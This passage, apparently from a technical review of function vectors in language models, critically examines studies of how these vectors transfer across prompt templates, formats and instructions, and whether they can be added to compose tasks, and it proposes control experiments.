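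The choice of template matters even if the gap is small. With the same template for source and recipient, accuracy on antonyms ranged from 10% for "x has the opposite meaning of" to 92% for "Given the word x, the antonym is". On capitals it ranged from 22% to 88%. Nadaf attributes failed transfer mainly to weak source templates, because a vector's accuracy in its own template correlates strongly with its accuracy in others (0.80 to 0.93). But the analysis appears to combine all the tasks, and easy tasks will tend to have high accuracy in both cases, so correlations within each task would be better evidence. The angle between two templates' vectors was nearly useless for predicting transfer once the task was known.

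### Recipient prompts that already name the task

The main weakness of Nadaf's study is that every template names its task, even symbolic ones such as "capital(x) =". A transfer result therefore can't show that the vector identifies the relation.

Without a vector, Llama 3.1 8B gets only 8% of capitals right in these prompts, but it gets 84% with five demonstrations, so it can evidently produce most of the answers. Since the prompt also specifies the relation, the model probably fails because it continues in some other way, for instance by describing the city or listing further questions. A vector that made it answer immediately, in a word or two, might therefore achieve much of the gain without containing anything about capitals.

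The correlation between accuracy with and without the vector (0.72 to 0.87) fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because it would also appear if some tasks were easier for the model than others.

Vectors from other tasks, which the study already has, would make a good control. If the antonym vector raised accuracy in "The capital of x is" nearly as much as the capitals vector did, most of the effect would come from the answer format. If the antonym vector made the model name opposites or had no effect, the case that the capitals vector carries task-specific content would be much stronger.

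Todd and colleagues' templates are better for testing whether the vector identifies the task, because "x:" and "f(x):" give no hint of it. Transfer looks less complete with those templates, but the two studies also differ in their models, their vectors and how they choose settings. Nadaf's study searches over layers and strengths, which may hide cases where a vector transfers only after new tuning. A study could combine the advantages of both by pairing every source template with every recipient template, as Nadaf's does, but using templates that don't name the task.

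Both studies also use only fairly similar English prompts. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from French or multiple-choice prompts made the model more likely to produce French words or the brackets around answer options, so larger changes of format affect what a vector encodes.

### A stricter test in natural text

Nobody appears to have tested function vectors in ordinary text in a way that would detect their unwanted effects. Recent work on steering vectors for behaviours such as refusing requests offers some suitable methods.

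A test would need unrelated text as well as sentences with a query. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) uses 120 prompts per behaviour where steering should have an effect and 100 where it should have none. For an antonym vector, the prompts where it should have no effect could be passages from news reports, instructions and stories, with the vector inserted at every generated token as before. The experimenter would count how often the continuation with the vector reverses a meaning that the continuation without it kept.

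It would also need a broad measure of side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models and found widespread side effects. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of them, so it isn't enough to decide which behaviours to check. An equivalent test for function vectors would measure how the antonym vector changes the model's translations, factual answers and arithmetic.

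Fluency should be measured separately. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering towards various traits and personas produced text that scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. *AutoLexSteer* tracks the change in perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. But as *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* points out, perplexity can be low for mindless repetition and high for good but complex prose. Human ratings and a measure of repetition would cover some of what perplexity misses.

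Average scores can also hide damage to individual examples. Nadaf found that vectors almost never lowered average accuracy on a task below the zero-shot level. But if a vector corrects 40 answers out of 100 and spoils 10 that were right, the average still rises by 30 points. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering behaviours worked on average but often had the opposite effect on single examples. Nadaf acknowledges that such failures could occur even when average accuracy holds up. Reporting how many correct answers the vector spoils would be easy and informative.

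Finally, the experimenter should compare the function vector with a random vector of equal length. For a function vector $v$, one can draw each entry of a vector $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution and rescale the result:

$$r = \lVert v \rVert \, \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert}$$

Inserting $r$ at the same layer, tokens and strength shows what any disturbance of that size does to the model. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) used this control for vectors meant to improve reasoning in models that also take images, and the random vectors didn't reproduce the gains. A random vector would be very unlikely to produce the right antonym half the time in Todd and colleagues' test, so the control is more useful for explaining the side effects than the accuracy. If random vectors made unrelated text just as repetitive, the damage would come from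 the size of the intervention rather than the task.

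## Whether one relation gives one vector across formats and instructions

A vector can work in many kinds of prompt even if each kind would produce a different vector. For example, an antonym vector from English demonstrations might make a model give opposites in a French prompt, even though French demonstrations produce a very different vector with the same effect. Testing whether a vector transfers to new templates therefore can't establish that the formats share a single antonym vector. To check that, researchers have to extract vectors from several formats and compare them.

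In two studies, the function vector for a relation depended on the kind of prompt it came from. Opiełka and colleagues varied the format of the demonstrations, and Davidson and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with instructions. If a model had one internal representation of "opposite", then English demonstrations, French demonstrations, a multiple-choice quiz and a written instruction should all have led to it.

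### Seven relations in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, word to category (apple → fruit), cause to effect (rain → wet), translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. In one multiple-choice item, the model sees "minute" with the options "conservative", "hour", "retail" and "awake", and must answer with the letter for "hour". The wrong options are answers to other items of the same relation.

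The researchers ran 1,050 prompts, 50 for each of the 21 combinations, through Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. Open-ended prompts had five demonstrations and multiple-choice prompts had three.

They chose the function-vector heads by average indirect effect (AIE) and computed one vector per prompt. To corrupt a prompt for the scoring, they replaced its inputs with unrelated words, as in "house → cold, eagle → small". They averaged the scores over all three formats, whereas Todd and colleagues used only English open-ended prompts. Any dependence on format therefore can't come from scoring the heads in a single format.

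### Representational similarity analysis

Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It measures whether a head gives similar outputs for prompts that share some property, such as the relation.

The experimenter records one head's output at the last token of every prompt and computes the cosine similarity of each pair of outputs. With four prompts, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

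| | Antonym, open-ended | Antonym, multiple choice | Category, open-ended | Category, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | 1 | | | |
| Antonym, multiple choice | 0.70 | 1 | | |
| Category, open-ended | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | |
| Category, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 |

The experimenter then writes down a second matrix of the same size, the design matrix, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a relation and a 0 for every other pair. Here the two antonym prompts get a 1, and so do the two category prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between the entries below the diagonal in the two matrices:

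$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho(\mathrm{RSM}_{\ell j}, \mathrm{DM})$$

$\mathrm{RSM}_{\ell j}$ is the head's similarity matrix, $\mathrm{DM}$ is the design matrix, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the values. In the example, the two pairs that share a relation have the highest similarities, 0.70 and 0.65, so the head scores 0.83. This is the maximum for this example, because the design matrix has only zeros and ones, which can't match the order of six different similarities.

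Another head might give 0.80 and 0.90 for the pairs that share a format, 0.10 and 0.12 for the pairs that share a relation, and 0.04 and 0.05 for the pairs that share neither. Its score for the relation would be exactly 0. It would score 0.83 with a design matrix that marked shared formats instead.

Opiełka and colleagues scored every head over all 1,050 prompts and summed the outputs of the top few to get what they call a concept vector. It differs from a function vector only in which heads are summed. The scoring involves no intervention, so a high score shows that a head's output follows the relation, but not that later layers use that output.

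### Function vectors group by format

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped mainly by format. Vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered seven relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped by relation, although a within-format similarity of 0.55 suggests that they keep some format information. In all four models, concept vectors reflected the relation more and the format less than function vectors did. Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for this property, so the difference is partly by design. It is more informative that such heads exist and that the causal ranking misses them.

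Function vectors differ more sharply between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts than between languages. In an earlier study of the two Llama models, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that function vectors from open-ended prompts in two languages still grouped by relation. Vectors from multiple-choice prompts formed a separate group regardless of relation. This is not very surprising, because a multiple-choice prompt sets a partly different task, in which the model has to find the answer in the prompt and report its label.

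When Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word instead of the letter, the function vectors still grouped by format, so answering with letters doesn't cause this grouping. They also built vectors from only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for each format. Within multiple choice, these vectors grouped by relation, but vectors for the same relation in different formats were still nearly at right angles. The format information therefore doesn't come only from heads that specialise in multiple choice.

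The vectors could still share a component for the relation. Suppose the format accounts for 90% of a vector's squared length and the relation for 10%. Vectors for different relations in one format would then have a similarity of about 0.9, as observed. Vectors for the same relation in two formats would have a similarity of only 0.1, even if their relation components were identical. Subtracting each format's average vector before the comparison would test for a shared component. The angle between vectors is also a poor guide to their effects, as Nadaf's results on transfer between templates showed.

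### Nearly separate sets of heads

The table shows how many heads the causal ranking and the relation ranking have in common.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The strongest heads of each kind are almost entirely different, although they lie in similar layers. But the two properties are related, since the sets of 100 heads overlap about three times as much as random sets would. Two random sets of that size would share about 10 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, and about 2 in the 70B model, which has 5,120.

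For some relations, researchers have searched for invariant heads and found none. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues tested "previous" and "next" in familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday) and in rows of symbols where the model had to pick the item before or after an asterisk. No head scored above 0.16, while the best score for antonyms, categories and translation was 0.75, close to the maximum possible of about 0.82 for three relations. Yet the 70B model got 98% of the familiar lists and 62% of the symbol rows right. A model can evidently handle a relation in several settings without a shared vector that this method can detect. One could also object that recalling the day after Monday and finding the item after an asterisk are different tasks, even though both are called "next".

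### Steering an ambiguous prompt

To test whether concept vectors affect behaviour, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that demonstrate two relations. The first three demonstrations show the relation being tested and the next two show translation into French, for example "tall → short, wet → dry, hot → cold, dog → chien, house → maison, salty →". Models tend to continue with the French translation. The researchers added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured the change in the probability of the English answer, averaged over 100 prompts per relation.

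For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without a vector assigned a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability increased most, in percentage points, with antonym vectors extracted from each format.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
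| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts produced an antonym, but in the wrong language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter, and none of the tokens that gained most appeared to be an antonym.

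Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did. This suggests that the vectors carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language and that the prompt determines which one. The effect was substantial only in the two larger models.

Across all relations, function vectors from English open-ended prompts usually gave the largest gains, but those from other formats, especially multiple choice, often lost their effect. Concept vectors gave smaller gains that depended less on the source. Opiełka and colleagues also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the model's whole next-word distribution after steering with vectors from different formats. The distributions were closer for concept vectors in all four models. This measure favours weak vectors, since a vector with no effect would score perfectly whatever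 its source. The "salty" example is better evidence of consistency because the concept vectors had large effects there.

A Spanish version of the test suggests that the output language depends on the prompt rather than the concept vector. The demonstrations gave Spanish antonyms, then translations from Spanish into English, and were followed by a query such as "vivo" (alive). Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, "muerto", rather than an English word. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in the original test.

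The settings may make function vectors look more tied to their format than they usually are. Opiełka and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the strength on antonym prompts, then used the same values for function vectors and concept vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, they used five heads at strength 10, while Todd and colleagues used 100 heads at strength 1 in a model of the same size. A tenfold increase in strength also amplifies whatever the vector contains about the format. But in their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues used 100 heads at strength 1 for function vectors, and those from multiple-choice antonym prompts still had almost no effect on ambiguous prompts. Concept vectors from multiple choice also had almost no effect in that study. The consistency of concept vectors across formats therefore depends on how the heads are selected and what strength is used, and it may be less robust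 than the later results suggest.

Concept vectors have little effect in zero-shot prompts. The 2025 study reports 50% accuracy for function vectors and 14% for concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, and 58% and 2% in the 70B model. The concept vectors came from only three heads, which may have put them at a disadvantage, but Opiełka and colleagues found little effect again in 2026. They suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. The format information that makes function vectors inconsistent across formats may also be why they work in zero-shot prompts, which don't indicate what kind of answer to produce.

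### Patching from one format into another

Patching only within one format might bias the causal ranking toward format-specific heads. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues patched each head's average output from correct prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| From | Into | Highest AIE | Function-vector heads in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
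| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

None of the top five concept-vector heads appeared in any of the six top-five lists. The function-vector heads therefore have the strongest causal effects across formats too, at least when the recipient prompt is open-ended. The tiny effects in multiple-choice prompts are weak evidence about any head, because the correct letter changes from item to item and an average output can't specify it.

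Patching in a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended answer by 0.23 on average, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly at right angles. The outputs may share a small component that identifies the relation, or later layers may respond in the same way to quite different inputs. Patching in outputs from a different relation would test whether the effect is specific to the relation. If the multiple-choice output for categories worked as well in antonym prompts as the one for antonyms, the head would be supplying something more general than the relation.

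Opiełka and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of vector as one between invariance and equivariance. Let $f(x)$ be the vector that a prompt $x$ produces, and let $t$ be a change of format that keeps the relation. Then

$$\text{invariance: } f(t(x)) = f(x), \qquad \text{equivariance: } f(t(x)) = t'(f(x))$$

where $t'$ is a change to the vector that corresponds to the change in the prompt. An invariant antonym vector would be the same in English and French. An equivariant one would change in a way that matches the language, as when the function vector from French prompts produces French antonyms. On this view, a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", while a concept vector encodes "antonym".

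The French results fit this description better than the multiple-choice ones, where the steered model produced a bracket but no visible antonym. Strict equivariance also requires that switching from English to French change every relation's vector by the same rule. Opiełka and colleagues didn't test this.

Later work by the same group suggests that concept-vector heads matter more for behaviour than patching indicates. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. They ranked heads separately by causal effect and by how consistently each head encoded the pattern across alphabets and answer formats (the concept score), then zeroed the outputs of progressively more heads in each order. Removing heads in order of causal effect lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage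 points more than removing random heads did. Removing them in order of concept score lowered accuracy more than random removal did in all 17 models, by up to 20.7 points.

This doesn't contradict the patching results, which concern sufficiency rather than necessity. But the 20.7-point loss occurred after Pinier and colleagues removed almost a fifth of all heads, and a set that large probably includes many heads that also rank high on causal effect. Removing only the concept-vector heads that rank low on causal effect would show how much of the loss comes from those heads alone.

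### Vectors from written instructions

Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". They gave Llama 3.1 405B demonstrations of 50 tasks and had it write about 200 short and 200 longer instructions for each. For each smaller model they tested, they kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy. They then followed Todd and colleagues' procedure with the top 20 heads, but corrupted the prompts by replacing the instruction with uninformative text. For comparison, they used the same models to extract vectors from demonstrations.

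In the best models, instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Given the written instructions instead, the four models that Davidson and colleagues focused on reached 71% to 85%. The vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. They had little effect in the base Llama 3.1 8B, apparently because the fixed layer suited that model badly. Vectors from demonstrations did best in shuffled-label prompts, and vectors from instructions did best in zero-shot prompts. In each case, those prompts were closer to the ones used to select the heads.

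Demonstrations and instructions mostly selected different heads. The top 20 heads for each shared seven in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the two kinds of prompt do use some of the same heads. The shared heads still produced different outputs for the two kinds of prompt. Their outputs for short and long instructions were more alike than their outputs for instructions and demonstrations, although this difference shrank in later layers.

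Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four main models. If the two carried the same information, any gain should come only from the stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues measured that effect by adding the same vector twice, which in some models worked about as well as adding both. Combining the vectors had a clearer advantage when the vectors were tested in the setting that suited them less. The two vectors probably complement each other, but the stronger intervention accounts for some of the gain.

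Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from mismatched parts, for example by taking the heads that ranked highest for instructions and summing their outputs on demonstrations. Accuracy always fell, but it usually fell less with this combination than when they summed the demonstration heads' outputs on instructions. The causal scores seem to show the same asymmetry. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction heads scored 0.0037 on demonstrations, while the demonstration heads scored 0.0019 on instructions. The researchers conclude that models follow instructions partly through heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

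The causal scores only weakly support this conclusion, because the top heads generally have larger effects on demonstrations. The demonstration heads score 0.0147 on demonstrations, and the instruction heads score 0.0067 on instructions. Relative to these values, the instruction heads keep 25% of the available effect when the prompt type changes, and the demonstration heads keep 28%. In the other three models, the demonstration heads keep 33% to 50% and the instruction heads keep 16% to 23%, which reverses the asymmetry. Davidson and colleagues point out that the median head scores higher on instructions, but its effect is too close to zero to indicate much about the scale for the top heads.

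They acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method misses, and suggest trying Hendel and colleagues' task vectors. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, had used such vectors in three models that accept text and images. They extracted vectors from text examples, image examples or an instruction, and used them to replace the hidden state in a prompt that contained only an image. In the best model, Idefics2, vectors from text examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 1% to 51%. A vector from a single instruction did about as well as one from five examples.

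Luo and colleagues conclude that the task vector is invariant to format and to whether the task comes as text or images. Most of their evidence is about transfer, which different vectors could also achieve. A two-dimensional plot in which vectors from text and image examples group by task is more direct evidence of similarity. The contrast with function vectors may come partly from the method, since a whole hidden state contains much more than the outputs of a few selected heads.

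Averaging the instruction vector with the vector from five examples improved accuracy by a further 18%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task while the examples clarify the form of the answer, in which case the two vectors aren't interchangeable. But averaging two noisy copies of the same vector would also improve accuracy. Comparing this gain with that from averaging vectors from two separate sets of examples would distinguish these explanations.

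## Adding and subtracting vectors to compose tasks

If function vectors have a regular geometry, adding and subtracting the vectors for simple tasks should give working vectors for more complex ones. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists of words. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can pick the first or the last country, and then either copy it or name its capital:

| | Copy | Capital |
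|---|---|---|
| First item | Italy | Rome |
| Last item | France | Paris |

They extracted function vectors for First-Copy, First-Capital and Last-Copy from demonstrations of each task, and combined them into a vector for Last-Capital:

$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

The experimenter adds this vector to a zero-shot prompt that contains only a list of countries, and counts how often the model outputs the capital of the last one, a task that was not in any of the demonstrations used to build the vector.

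### The parallelogram

If the composed vector equals the one extracted from demonstrations of Last-Capital, then

$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} - v_{\text{Last-Copy}} = v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

Switching from copying to naming the capital then shifts the vector in the same direction and by the same amount for either position, so the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. This happens exactly when each vector splits into a part $s$ for the position and a part $r$ for the operation. In the sum, the parts for "first" and "copy" cancel:

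$$(s_{\text{Last}} + r_{\text{Copy}}) + (s_{\text{First}} + r_{\text{Capital}}) - (s_{\text{First}} + r_{\text{Copy}}) = s_{\text{Last}} + r_{\text{Capital}}$$

A model's function vectors probably share some content, such as a signal to answer briefly. Adding Last-Copy to First-Capital includes this content twice, and subtracting First-Copy also removes the duplicate.

Real vectors fit this pattern approximately at best. The composed vector contains sampling error from three averages instead of one, and a model may handle "the capital of the last item" in a way that doesn't separate into selecting the last item and finding its capital.

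### Eight tasks in three models

Todd and colleagues built eight composed vectors this way, replacing "capital" with other operations. Each cell of the table gives, in order, the accuracy with ten demonstrations, with the vector extracted from demonstrations of the full task, and with the composed vector.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
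| English to French | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.75 / 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.13 / 0.17 |
| Antonym | 0.25 / 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Present to past tense | 0.89 / 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 / 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.89 / 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 / 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.95 |
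| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.60 / 0.68 |
| Product to company | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Average | 0.60 / 0.31 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.62 / 0.65 |

The composition scores include queries that the model gets wrong with ten demonstrations, unlike Todd and colleagues' main scores for single vectors. A vector can therefore score higher than the demonstrations, as composed vectors do in 7 of the 24 cases.

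Composed vectors did better than extracted ones in 17 cases and equally well in three, although many of the differences were only a few points. On average, composed vectors did clearly better in GPT-J, slightly better in Llama 2 70B and slightly worse in Llama 2 13B. Demonstrations did better on average than either kind of vector in all three models.

The results for capitals are the hardest to interpret. In GPT-J, the composed vector scored four times as high as the extracted one and almost twice as high as the demonstrations. Composition succeeded here, but the gap between the two vectors is evidence against an exact parallelogram, because identical vectors would have had the same accuracy. GPT-J mostly fails at this task even with demonstrations, so the vector extracted from them may carry only a weak signal. The three simpler tasks may be easier for the model and give cleaner vectors.

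In Llama 2 13B the order is reversed. The extracted vector works well (0.73), and the composed one is half as accurate. Only the 70B model gives the result a parallelogram predicts, with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.94. Even there, the two vectors could be quite different and still produce the same answers.

Translation into French fails in all three models, with the composed vector's accuracy never exceeding 0.17. Composition may not be the only cause. In Llama 2 70B, the ordinary English-to-French vector does poorly even on single words, and the vector extracted from demonstrations of the full list task reaches only 0.13. In the two smaller models, however, the composed vector is less than half as accurate as the extracted one, so composition does seem to reduce accuracy. Testing the First-English-French vector on its own task would show how well that component works before composition.

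*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, a November 2026 paper on additive analogies among model weights, cites the composition result as showing that simple analogies between function vectors can trigger the right procedures for novel tasks. This fits the results for capitals in the 70B model, but not the results for French in any of the three models.

### Controls that would test the parallelogram

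Todd and colleagues don't report how each vector scores on Last-Capital by itself. If the vectors work as intended, First-Capital produces "Rome" and Last-Copy produces "France", so neither should score well. But the First-Capital vector might convey "capital" strongly and "first" only weakly. If the model then picked one of five countries at random, it would name the right capital 20% of the time, and more often if it favoured items near the end of the prompt. Without those scores, or a score with no vector at all, we can't tell how much of the 0.60 comes from combining the vectors.

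The subtracted vector needs a control as well. An experimenter could leave out First-Copy, or replace it with an unrelated function vector or a random vector of the same length. If Last-Copy plus First-Capital worked just as well after any of these changes, the sum's success would not depend on removing "first" and "copy". Varying the strength of the sum would also help, because the composed vector may be longer than the extracted one and gain accuracy for that reason alone.

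The most direct test of the parallelogram is the distance between the composed and the extracted vector, which needs no insertion. Cosine similarity alone would be misleading here. Suppose the four function vectors all have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.9, so that no task is closer to one than to another and there is no parallelogram. The composed vector then still has a cosine of 0.82 with the extracted one:

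$$\cos(v^*, v_{\text{Last-Capital}}) = \frac{0.9 + 0.9 - 0.9}{\sqrt{3 + 2(0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9)}} \approx 0.82$$

This similarity comes entirely from content that all four vectors share. Distances are more informative here, since the composed vector is about 0.63 from the extracted one, while each of the three vectors used to compose it is only 0.45 away. In a true parallelogram, the composed vector would be much closer than any of those three. High shared similarity is a realistic concern because Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors for different relations were about this similar within one type of format.

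Tests of word analogies have a similar fault. In the standard test, the experimenter computes "king" minus "man" plus "woman" from word vectors and finds the nearest word other than those three. Tal Linzen pointed out in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies* (2016) that the right answer is sometimes just the nearest neighbour of one of the input words. The subtraction may then contribute little, and word vectors can pass the test without a consistent offset across word pairs.

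The function-vector test is less prone to this fault because the model has to carry out the task, and the experimenter doesn't search for a nearest neighbour. A composed vector that was merely close to First-Capital would normally make the model output the wrong city. But a composed vector can still succeed mainly because of one of the vectors in the sum. Researchers can check for this in both kinds of test by comparing the full sum with its parts.

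### Choosing an item and transforming it

Every composed task in the table combines choosing a word from a list with transforming that word. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work because one mechanism locates the word and another transforms it, which would let a vector trigger both without interference.

These tasks are also unusually well suited to addition because the order of the steps doesn't matter. Taking the last country in a list and naming its capital gives "Paris", and so does converting the whole list to capitals and taking the last one. For other pairs of transformations, the order can change the result. Doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 first gives 8. A sum of two vectors is the same in either order, so the sum for "double" and "add 1" can't specify which result to produce. Sometimes the model could work out the order from the inputs. For example,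 a landmark has a country but no capital, so the step that finds the country has to come first.

Todd and colleagues didn't test such sequences. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tried three combined tasks in GPT-J, including giving the antonym of an English word in French. They took the average hidden state for each single task and averaged the two. They compared this with conceptors, which are matrices that multiply the hidden state and keep mainly the directions in which a task's states lie:

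$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

Here $R$ is the correlation matrix of the task's hidden states, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the state the conceptor lets through. On all three tasks, combining two conceptors with a matrix version of "and" worked better than averaging two vectors. For French antonyms, it also worked better than a vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task.

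This is only weak evidence against adding function vectors. The plain average of the hidden state performs poorly even on single tasks. In Postmus and Abreu's tests, it reached 21% on antonyms and 19% on English to French, while conceptors reached 52% and 59%. Averaging two vectors also halves the strength of each, although tuning the overall strength can compensate.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, used stronger vectors, which they trained instead of extracting. For each task, they used ten word pairs to find the vector that made the correct answers most likely when added at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B. Penalizing large entries kept the vector from overfitting the ten pairs. They then added the vectors for two tasks and compared the sum with a vector trained directly on the combined task.

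| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym in French | 32% | 55% |
| Antonym in German | 24% | 55% |
| Synonym in French | 64% | 77% |
| Synonym in German | 60% | 78% |

The antonym results are more informative. The antonym vector alone produced correct answers 51% of the time, and the French vector alone 80%. If the two steps succeeded independently, about 41% of French antonyms would be correct. The observed 32% is not far below that, which suggests that the two vectors combine fairly well.

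The 64% accuracy on French synonyms looks too high. The synonym vector alone was right only 35% of the time, so accuracy would be about 28% if the two steps succeeded independently. A likely reason is that an English word and its synonym often have the same French translation. "Big" and "large" can both become "grand", so the French vector alone would get many of these right. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how single vectors score on the combined tasks, which would test this explanation.

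Their results show that addition can sometimes combine two transformations, at least when the vectors are trained, but leave open whether the vectors a model forms from demonstrations combine in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with function vectors doesn't help answer that question, because their baselines seem to have gone wrong. With ten demonstrations, Llama 3 8B got no exact matches on three of the four single tasks.

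Adding two vectors may also fail because of a limit of the model. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studied questions that require two factual steps and confirmed that models can do each step separately but still fail to combine them. When models succeed, they sometimes compute the intermediate answer and sometimes go straight to the final one, with no detectable trace of the intermediate answer. If a model has learned a combined task as a single step, there is little reason to expect that task's vector to be the sum of the vectors for its two parts.

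### Adding up demonstrations of one task

A different kind of addition takes place within a single prompt. Wang and colleagues asked whether the function vector of a prompt with several demonstrations is a sum of contributions from each. To isolate demonstration $i$, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that demonstration and the query, and summed the outputs of the function-vector heads. This gave a vector $v_i$. They then looked for weights $w_i$ that best reproduce the vector of the full prompt:

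$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

They fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so each weight describes a position in the prompt rather than a particular example. In Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructed vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the originals and a mean $R^2$ (the share of variation explained by the fit) of at least 0.875. The reconstructed vectors kept most of the originals' effect on accuracy when inserted into zero-shot prompts.

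A close fit was not guaranteed, even though an attention head's output is by definition a weighted sum of what it reads. The weights depend on the whole prompt, so blocking all but one demonstration could have changed them in ways that one fixed set of weights can't capture.

Part of the fit arises because demonstrations of the same task evidently give similar vectors, so averaging almost any of them gets fairly close to the target. When Wang and colleagues used demonstration vectors from other prompts for the same task, the mean cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85. The prompt's own demonstrations did clearly better, so the individual examples matter too. The fit was worse with 20 demonstrations, where the cosine fell below 0.925 in six of eight checks on two Gemma models, to as low as 0.846. Even so, the reconstructed vectors kept at least 82% of the accuracy.

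The weights show which demonstrations contribute most. In one test, some pairs fit either "past tense" or "copy the word" (let → let), and others fit only past tense (make → made). Among ten demonstrations, the three clear pairs received 32% of the heads' attention when the demonstrations couldn't attend to one another, and 61% when they could. The model thus uses earlier examples to identify the informative ones.

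None of this bears on whether vectors for different tasks can be added. Suppose each antonym demonstration gives a vector $t + e_i$, where $t$ is common to the task and $e_i$ is particular to the example. If the weights sum to 1, the result is

$$\sum_i w_i (t + e_i) = t + \sum_i w_i e_i$$

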